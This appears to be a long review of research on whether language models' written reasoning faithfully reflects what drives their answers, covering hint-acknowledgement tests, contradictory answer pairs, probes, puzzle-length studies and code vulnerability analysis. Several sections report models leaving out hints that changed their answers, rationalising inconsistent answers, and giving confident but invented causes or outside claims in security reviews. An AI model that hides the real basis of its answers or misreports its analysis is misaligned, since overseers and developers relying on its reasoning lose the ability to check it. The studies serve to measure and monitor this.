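No single percentage can show how open a model is about its reasons, because the result depends heavily on the judge and also on the test. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest rate of all 12 models by one judging method and is in the middle by the other. R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's experiment and almost twice that in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

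The type of hint made a large difference too. Claude judged that the models acknowledged the supposed leak from the answer key in 79.4% of the cases where it changed the answer, the professor in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

Hints are artificial, and researchers can only check whether a model reports an influence they already know about. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided both problems by asking ordinary questions in pairs. If the correct answer to "Is X south of Y?" is no, the answer to "Is Y south of X?" should be yes. They wrote 4,834 pairs about places, films, books and other subjects, left out ambiguous ones, and had 15 models answer each question ten times.

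One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat. In the published example, it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example published for that question, it argued that places so far apart are not south of each other "in any practical sense". Each argument looks plausible alone, but the model could not have been applying the same rule to both questions.

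The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
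| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that trained reasoning helps. The rate was 1.84% with reasoning off, and only two pairs were affected with it on. The rate rose slightly with a larger reasoning budget, because the model made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

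Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions might instead arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls. The reasoning could then be a faithful account of the facts it used. They think this is unlikely to explain everything, because some models kept their facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and probes could partly detect the leaning before the reasoning began. They still describe their evidence about the cause as preliminary.

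R1's contradiction rate of 0.37% is compatible with its failure to acknowledge a quarter or more of the hints that changed its answer, because the two rates have different denominators. The contradiction rate covers every pair of questions, including the many that R1 got right, while the hint rate covers only answers that a hint changed. The contradiction test also misses any influence that affects both questions in a pair consistently, so a low rate rules out one kind of hidden bias but doesn't show that the model reports all its reasons.

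### How reasoning can guide an answer and omit its cause

A model's written reasoning can lead to its answer and still leave out a hint that shaped the reasoning. Suppose a comment above the C function says "audited, safe". The comment might lead a model to write only about the length check, without trying a negative number or mentioning the comment. That reasoning would lead it to answer "safe", perhaps even if someone deleted the comment before it answered.

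Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately with a method called causal mediation analysis. Let x be the plain question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with a hint and c_h the reasoning it then writes. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

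indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the question stays plain but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote with the hint. Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. If it rises to 30% with only the hint and to 55% with only the altered reasoning, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 45.

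Zaman and Srivastava applied this to chains of thought that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small instruction-tuned models on all three question sets. It was also significant for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning-trained model, on the StrategyQA questions. But when the prompt gave the answer in a metadata tag, Qwen3-32B's indirect effect was negative, so its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

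The team probably classified some hints as unmentioned when the chain of thought did mention them, because the model that checked for this found only 31% of the chains of thought that mentioned the hint. The team repeated two of its other tests after excluding all text that contained words from the hint, and its conclusions stayed the same.

The results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues support the same conclusion. In some distilled models, confidence in a hinted answer rose steadily during reasoning that never mentioned the hint. In the reasoning-trained models, confidence was usually high from the start and stayed high, even when the text acknowledged the hint. Whether an explanation mentions the hint therefore doesn't show whether the explanation influenced the answer.

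Zaman and Srivastava argue that many omissions make an explanation incomplete rather than false, since no short text can list everything that affected a decision. When they sampled 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Sampling more responses from the small models made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in a mark beside an option. The distinction between incomplete and false is fair, but someone who reads only one explanation may still not learn what decided the answer, and in a security review the omitted factor may be the one that matters.

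Probes can sometimes detect an influence that the text omits. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer when the reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the reasoning began, the probes had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. At the end of the reasoning, they distinguished answers caused by the hint from answers that matched it for other reasons, and did so better than GPT-5 nano given the entire chain of thought.

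In one set of tests on Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint before answering, though nothing in the text showed this.

### What a reader gains from the reasoning

Despite these omissions, the reasoning usually reveals more than the final response does. In a rough keyword search, Young found words connected with the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final responses. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final responses. Across all 12 models, users who saw only the final response would miss about two-thirds of these references.

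OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, when it reported that reading a model's reasoning reveals more than reading its outputs alone. That advantage could shrink if future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

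## Does the analysis survive rewording, greater length and unfamiliar problems?

Researchers can also change the problem rather than the reasoning. A procedure for adding numbers works the same way whether they count apples or aircraft, so a model that follows one should do about as well when the names and numbers change. Longer problems have more steps that can go wrong, so its accuracy should fall with length, at a rate that depends on how often it gets a step wrong. A model that has only learned what solutions to familiar problems look like may fail on unfamiliar problems, even short ones.

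In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, by turning school word problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. The models they tested are now obsolete. Mirzadeh and other members of that team then used puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, used four puzzles:

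- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only the top disc of a stack can move, and no disc can sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. They can't move backwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor can be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
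- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training. It also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero for both. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their token limits.

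Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the procedure. This result is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, because the procedure specifies every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the procedure there was a search that tries legal moves and backs out of dead ends, so it didn't tell the model which move to make.

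### What the Hanoi arithmetic rules out

To move the largest of n discs, the player must first move the n − 1 discs above it to the spare peg. The largest disc then moves once, and the other n − 1 discs move back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n discs take 2ⁿ − 1. The table shows how quickly this grows. Its last two columns give the chance of listing every move correctly if each move is right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

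| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | No mistakes at 99% | No mistakes at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 | 0.03% |

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models might have run out of tokens. At Lawsen's figure of 10 tokens per move, Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens was enough to list the moves for 12 discs but not for 13. But the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and a full solution for eight takes only about 4% of the limit.

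Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and argues that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long" and that the pattern continued. Stopping early may explain some incomplete lists, but not wrong moves. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and that Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from the revised paper. But most of the models' failures began at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists.

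The table also gives a reason, separate from the output limit, why a sudden drop doesn't prove that the model has stopped following the procedure. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time. On a graph with discs along the bottom, that looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally reliable at every move. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 without random sampling and it still collapsed, but this doesn't rule out occasional errors as the cause, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

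The position of the first mistake is better evidence. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate, the average number of moves before the first one should be the same however many discs there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but fewer than 50 with 12. Occasional mistakes alone don't easily explain that difference, although with 25 attempts per size it could be due to chance.

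Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. The models could evidently state the procedure, which is common in programming textbooks. Apple's experiment tested whether they could carry it out, so the two results are compatible. The Decoder reports that a Spanish team repeated Apple's key experiments and largely confirmed the observations, but disputed Apple's conclusion.

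### Have newer models solved the problem?

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed an oddity in how developers had trained the older models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". The article gives no test results for this claim, and the closest published experiments use either earlier models or different problems.

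In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. The newer models got further than the older ones, with GPT-5 Pro passing about 80% of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Average accuracy still fell steeply between the third and fourth levels, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. But the team counted a response as a collapse if it ran out of tokens or the checking program couldn't read it, so not all the collapses were failures of reasoning. They also treat an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, although their own formula for how slips accumulate produces the same kind of drop in the Tower of Hanoi.

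A more revealing experiment looked at individual moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current board. The model answered repeatedly until one move led by three votes. In a second version, whenever the first answers disagreed, the model wrote out the next eight moves from the current board and the one before it, and the vote used those longer answers. These are the shares of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved at low reasoning effort, without tools:

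| Checkers on each side | Moves | One move at a time | With eight-move answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers, never with 15 and nearly always with 16, so length can't explain the failures. It hardly ever made a mistake on most boards, but with 15 checkers it was wrong more than half the time on a few particular boards. Taking a vote among repeated attempts doesn't help on those boards, because the wrong move wins. Different models made mistakes on largely different boards, so the boards weren't inherently hard. In Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step.

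A model that applied the supplied strategy in the same way to every board wouldn't have such blind spots. But GPT-5.2 got past most of them when it wrote several moves in a row. It had the ability, but whether it used it depended on where it started.

Newer models have also failed on long calculations. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort on randomly generated logic problems. Each problem has a list of rules, and each rule has an on-off switch and names three of 12 bits. A rule fires if its switch is on and all three of its bits are 1. An example is labelled 1 if an odd number of rules fire, and 0 otherwise. The model sees the first part of the list and 32 new examples, and has to name the three bits in the next rule. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

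The model uses the same method however many rules it already has. For each example, it counts the known rules that fire, uses the label to work out whether the missing rule also fires, and then finds the three bits that fit.

| Known rules | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
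| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The models could write a program that carried out the method, so their failures without tools may have come from small errors in applying it. About half the known rules are switched on in each example, so going through all 32 examples takes about 240 checks with 15 rules, 2,000 with 127 and 4,100 with 255. If each check is 99.9% reliable, the chance of making no errors is about 79%, 13% and 2% respectively.

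In another test, two small Qwen3 models solved a step by running code. The researchers then turned off code execution but left the successful program in view, and accuracy on the next step was at most 0.4%. As with Apple's Hanoi procedure, having the instructions did little to help a model that couldn't carry them out reliably.

This shows that strong models still fail at long exact calculations without tools, but it doesn't refute Bubeck, whose claim was about Apple's results. Koplow and colleagues tested mainly the largest problems, so the results don't show where between 15 and 127 rules the failures begin.

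### Short but unfamiliar problems

A problem can also be hard for a model because it is unusual. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, it typically went wrong by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples are scarcer on the web, so models saw fewer of them in training. Lawsen's explanation for such gaps is that each Hanoi move requires almost no thought, whereas shorter planning puzzles can involve real choices. Both explanations may be true, and Apple's experiment can't distinguish between them.

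Results from the AIME mathematics competition also hint that familiarity matters. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier, but the models Apple tested did worse on them than on the 2024 problems. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data included some of the 2024 problems.

High scores on new problems can also mislead. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on visual puzzles that resemble analogies. According to Quanta Magazine, the models did very well but often relied on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For example, if the intended rule is to keep the tallest shape, and that shape always happens to be on the left, a model can solve every puzzle by keeping the leftmost shape. It has only described a surface pattern, and it will fail when the tallest shape is somewhere else.

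Tal Linzen's group at New York University studies how well models follow long sets of rules and has reported results similar to Apple's. Linzen told the magazine that people want AI systems to carry out algorithms reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

Surface resemblance has misled newer models too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.5 mistook one of them, a game about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, models also repeatedly confused unknown games with Tetris, Pong and other classics, and sometimes completed a level without understanding it.

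ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it. In one game it concluded that it was seeing a kind of timer and spent its opening moves clicking on that basis. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't stick to it. In a game based on reflection, it identified the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

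### What the proofs of 2026 establish

Other results from 2026 suggest that models can analyse unfamiliar problems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Koplow and colleagues cite this result as a sign that models can reason beyond their training data, even though they found sharp failures on their own problems.

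Proof checkers can test such arguments. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules of inference, however persuasive the text sounds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on one, according to Quanta Magazine. A proof that passes establishes that the theorem, as formally stated, is true and that the argument has no gaps. If an AI system wrote a long proof that passes, the system can produce a long, sound argument, which Apple's puzzles could not show.

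The checker doesn't record how often the same system fails. Suppose a model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 99% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose that a checker rejects every wrong step and the model can try each one up to five times. If the tries are independent, it gets stuck on a given step only once in 10 billion times, and it will almost certainly finish the proof. A moderately reliable model and a strict checker can together produce a flawless argument.

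Real attempts aren't fully independent, as the hard boards in Checker Jumping show, so the mathematicians' problems also required the models to find ideas that worked. But the calculation explains how a system can prove a famous theorem and still be inconsistent when nothing checks its steps. A checked proof also doesn't show whether the text the model wrote while searching faithfully describes how it found the argument.

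Another OpenAI result is better evidence about reasoning without a checker. The unit distance problem is to determine how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved this open problem in one shot in May 2026. Bubeck said the model had reasoned as a person would, adding that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean", a proof checker. He also said that anyone could read the chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models, so outsiders can't tell how closely it matches the original chain of thought. One success is also weak evidence of how often the model fails on other problems.

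### Three accounts of what the text does

Subbarao Kambhampati thinks models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the written reasoning to mumbling to jog one's memory. The words only have to make the right continuation more likely, whether or not they describe a thought process. He also argues that describing each step of a solution truthfully is harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

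If he is right, success should depend more on how close a problem is to the training data than on how long it is. Models should handle longer puzzles as developers train them on more examples, but the improvement should be uneven. Irrelevant text should also sometimes work as well as valid steps. The contrast between the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing fits these predictions, as do the imaginary games of Breakout and the small maze-solving models that learned from mismatched search logs.

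This account is weak because "approximate" is vague enough to cover almost any success. Koplow and colleagues generated their problems at random, so Sol could hardly have retrieved the answers to all ten shorter problems. It might have retrieved the method, but it still had to apply it correctly to new data, which is much of what people mean by reasoning.

Bubeck thinks models reason as people do. Two points support him. A model couldn't have retrieved a proof that didn't exist, and even a person who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would make mistakes writing out 1,023 moves by hand. If he is right, a model should be able to apply a method to an unfamiliar problem, valid steps should matter more than filler, and errors should build up gradually. The gains from written steps in mathematics fit these predictions, but the failures in Checker Jumping don't, because someone who could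 apply the strategy with 14 and 16 checkers wouldn't fail every time with 15.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model's imitation of thinking aloud qualifies as reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information, which can be purely behavioural. Such a model can test ideas, learn from its own output and correct itself, whether or not it understands what it writes. People also use rules of thumb they can't justify, and few reason like Newton about most things.

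Kempt and Lavie expect such reasoning to be brittle because models lack common sense and experience of the world. They predict that models can solve new problems but will also confuse cases that look alike and carry one wrong step through to the answer. This view fits nearly all the evidence, partly because it allows for both success and failure without predicting which will occur on a given problem. It is also compatible with much of Kambhampati's account of the mechanism, since he and they disagree mainly about what counts as reasoning.

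Kambhampati's account suggests that a model will find the faulty length check in the C function when the code resembles published examples of the same mistake, but may miss it when the mistake takes an unusual form. If Bubeck is right, a model that can follow −1 through one function should be able to follow it through another. Kempt and Lavie would expect a model to manage this often, but sometimes to accept a faulty check because it resembles a sound one.

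## Do models analyse code for security flaws or describe what looks dangerous?

Language models often judge correctly that code is vulnerable but point to the wrong part of it, and they often still call it vulnerable after a programmer has repaired the flaw. Reasoning-trained models explain flaws better than standard models do on short test programs. But when researchers reword those programs without changing the flaw, some of the reasoning-trained models lose nearly all of that advantage.

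### What a sound analysis has to trace

As with the C function with the faulty length check, a reviewer has to follow where data comes from and which values a check lets through. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, real flaw in the Linux operating system. A function for CD-ROM drives compared a number from the caller with the drive's capacity, but converted it to a smaller type first. A very large number could shrink in the conversion, pass the check and then point to memory outside the intended array.

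A reviewer also has to track the state of memory. A C program asks for a block of memory, uses it and then frees it so that the space can hold something else. The program reaches the block through pointers, which are variables that hold its address. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, define three common flaws by the state of the block:

- **Use-after-free:** the program reads or writes a block that it has already freed.
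- **Double free:** the program frees the same block again.
- **Memory leak:** the program loses its last pointer to a block without freeing it.

Several pointers can refer to one block of memory, so freeing it through one makes the others unsafe too. The line that frees a block looks the same in safe and unsafe code. The code is unsafe if anything uses the block afterwards, perhaps in a different function.

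### Right verdict, wrong cause

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models identify the cause of a flaw as well as its presence. They collected 114 real flaws of 26 types and paired each with the developers' patch, for a total of 228 pieces of code. They also included related code from the same project, such as the functions that call the flawed one. Six of the models were standard ones, including GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and four were trained to reason: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. One prompt gave no hint about the flaw, and another named a type of flaw and asked whether the code had it.

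Each model had to give a verdict and a root cause, meaning the specific condition and operation that create the flaw. GPT-5 then compared that cause with one that security experts had confirmed. A cause counted as a mismatch if it was generic or named the wrong variable, function or check.

The researchers scored verdicts and causes separately, using a measure called F1. Precision (P) is the share of reported flaws that are real, recall (R) is the share of real flaws that the model reports, and

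F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model is given 100 flawed functions and 100 repaired ones. It flags 80 of the flawed functions and wrongly reports the old flaw in 60 of the repaired ones, so its F1 for verdicts is 67%. If it gives the true cause for only 40 of the 80, the other 40 count as missed flaws, and its F1 for reasoning is 40%.

The real results were similar to this example. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 60–65% for verdicts and 29–50% for reasoning. When the prompt didn't name the type of flaw, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the flawed code but found the right cause in less than 10% of it. Across all models and both prompts, 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) came with a wrong cause. The share was 34.6% when the prompt didn't name the type of flaw and 26.1% when it did.

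These figures are less surprising given how poor the verdicts were. Only 52.5% of the models' 4,560 answers were correct, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 50%, so many of the correct verdicts will have been right by chance.

Experts who checked 400 of GPT-5's decisions as a judge disagreed with 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches it reported. If those rates hold for the correct verdicts, about 28.6% of them came with a wrong cause. The true figure could be even lower, because code can contain more than one flaw, and a model that named a different real flaw would be counted as wrong.

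Each model correctly explained both the flawed and the patched version of the code in fewer than 30% of pairs. The remaining pairs include those in which the model never found the flaw, so this result doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that models which find a flaw fail to understand the patch more than 70% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly reported that a function was vulnerable but gave the wrong cause, which can mislead a developer. The function used `strncpy`, which copies at most a given number of characters, and later `sprintf`, which writes formatted text without a length limit. The flaw was that the `strncpy` line could read beyond the memory it was meant to read. Claude blamed `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice".

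This explanation fits the reputations of the two functions better than it fits the code. Programmers often consider `strncpy` safer because it limits how many characters it copies. But a limit chosen to fit the destination doesn't stop `strncpy` from reading past the end of a shorter source that has no null terminator. A developer who trusted the report would probably change the `sprintf` line and leave the flaw in place.

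Lu and colleagues sorted the wrong explanations into 12 types. In most of them, the model misread how the code runs or used faulty logic, such as citing signs of a flaw while ignoring a check that rules it out. Models less often invented variables or functions that weren't in the code.

Even a correct root cause doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, since the model may have reached its verdict in some other way.

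### Does the explanation survive rewording?

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on code that had been changed to look different but keep the same flaw. They took 100 short programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial programs with known flaws, and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then made changes such as renaming variables and inserting code that has no effect. The table shows each model's F1 for reasoning before and after these changes.

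| Model | No hint | Flaw type named |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning-trained* | | |
| QwQ-32B | 89% → 72% | 89% → 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% → 58% | 87% → 71% |
| Grok-4 | 69% → 24% | 93% → 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 23% | 96% → 80% |
| *Standard* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% → 24% | 51% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% → 19% | 44% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 5% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% → 12% | 69% → 44% |
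| GPT-3.5 | 50% → 12% | 67% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% → 9% | 20% → 13% |

With no hint, all four reasoning-trained models beat every standard model on the original programs. After the rewording, QwQ-32B and R1 kept more than three-quarters of their scores, while Grok-4 and Gemini fell to the level of the best standard model. The comparison between R1 and V3 is the most informative because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 scored 58% on the reworded code and V3 scored 12%, which suggests that reasoning training can make the analysis much less sensitive to rewording. The results for Grok-4 and Gemini show that it doesn't always do so.

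Naming the type of flaw raised Gemini's score on the reworded code from 23% to 80% and Grok-4's from 24% to 73%. The hint turned an open search into a check for one kind of problem, but it did not reveal whether the code was flawed, since the prompt also named a type when the code was safe. Both models could evidently trace most of these flaws, but without the hint they often identified a different problem. The inserted code may have given them more possible flaws to consider. The hint did not improve QwQ-32B's score.

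Each set had only about 50 flawed programs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to improve after the rewording, and only when the prompt named the flaw. The researchers found that the model had recognised the inserted changes.

Models can look less sensitive to wording when only their verdicts are scored. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, renamed the variables, methods and classes in a set of Java test programs. GPT-5's F1 for verdicts fell only from 87% to 84%, GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 69%, and o3-mini's stayed at 86%. Renaming is a milder change than the ones Lu and colleagues made, and the test did not check whether the models identified the causes of the flaws. Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o explain warnings from a conventional code scanner, and its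 explanations implied a flaw existed even when the warning was a false alarm.

Newer models are sensitive to how real code is organised. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, collected changes that programmers commonly make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. They applied these to software with known flaws and checked that the flaws remained. An AI agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the patched one, which is much harder by luck than correctly judging whether code is flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code and 36.8% on the altered code.

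In one networking library, the developers themselves had put two related function calls in separate files while tidying the code. The agent found the flaw in the version from before this change, but in the later version it followed a false lead until it ran out of budget.

Part of the overall fall may be because the team kept only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code, so they started from versions that happened to suit it. But the kind of change also mattered, since success fell less, to 45.0%, after artificial changes such as renaming variables or deleting comments than after natural ones. Telling the agent which change to expect recovered 25.9 percentage points for the artificial changes but only 3.5 for the natural ones. Even at maximum reasoning effort, the agent did 25.1 points worse on the altered code than on the original.

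Information outside the code can also sway a model's verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that details such as who wrote the code generally influenced verdicts more for flaws that require following a value or an object through a function than for flaws with an obvious sign, such as `memcpy` without a length check. Models seem easier to sway when the code has no familiar feature that indicates whether it is safe.

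### Newer models and freed memory

Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested four more recent models on 64 use-after-free flaws in real C and C++ functions, along with the repaired versions. Two security experts read every response. The last column of the table can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Named the right flaw type | Called both versions vulnerable | Right about both versions |
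|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | About 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 33% | About 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | About 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 58% | About 8% |

GPT-5.5 had a false-positive rate of 49%, so it cleared 51% of the repaired functions. Overall accuracy is the average of that 51% and the share of flawed functions it flagged, so it must have flagged about 69% of the flawed ones. It flagged both versions in 44% of pairs, so it flagged only the flawed version in about 25%.

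The paper reports in its text that models flagged both versions of the code in up to 80% of pairs, but its table gives 33–58%. Even by the lower figures, the models often gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was present. They also named the right type of flaw far less often than they called flawed code vulnerable.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that removes an entry from a cache, a store of data that a program expects to need again. This is a simplified version with different names:

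```c
void evict(cache *c, int key) {
    entry *e = find(c, key);
    if (!e)
        return;
    unlist(c, key);      /* removes entry e */
    e->refs--;
    if (e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
        log_eviction(key, e->name);
    }
}
```

The comment beside `unlist` is out of date. That function only removes the key from the cache's index and frees nothing, so the next line can safely use `e`. The flaw comes later, when the program frees the name and the entry and then tries to log the name.

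In the example, the model correctly reports a use-after-free but gives the wrong location. It relies on the comment, treats `unlist` as freeing `e`, and identifies the line that reduces `e->refs` as the faulty one. A second model, acting as judge, also relies on the comment and accepts the explanation.

Moving the log line above the two `free` calls would remove the flaw, but the model's explanation would still seem to apply because the comment and the line after it would be unchanged. Tracking the state of `e` would show that the repaired function never uses `e` after freeing it.

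The audit also found that 19–34% of responses, depending on the model, made claims about other functions or a project's conventions that the code could not support. Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as publicly reported flaws, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models hardly ever cited outside knowledge. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with invented or unverifiable claims, which is hard to reconcile with these figures for any model except Sonnet 5.

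Hu and colleagues found that asking a recent model to explain its verdict does not ensure a sound analysis. They asked the models for a chain of thought, but the paper's main text doesn't state whether built-in reasoning was on or how much effort the models could use, so the results don't show how well the same models do at their highest reasoning settings.

In a larger test, six models filled in a structured record of their analysis that a program could partly check. Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with wrong ones. In both groups, for example, 39% of records contained a mistake about how the state of memory changed. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, but only 37 flawed functions were missed by all six. The models seem to share a tendency to flag code that resembles a flaw.

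### What an excerpt leaves out

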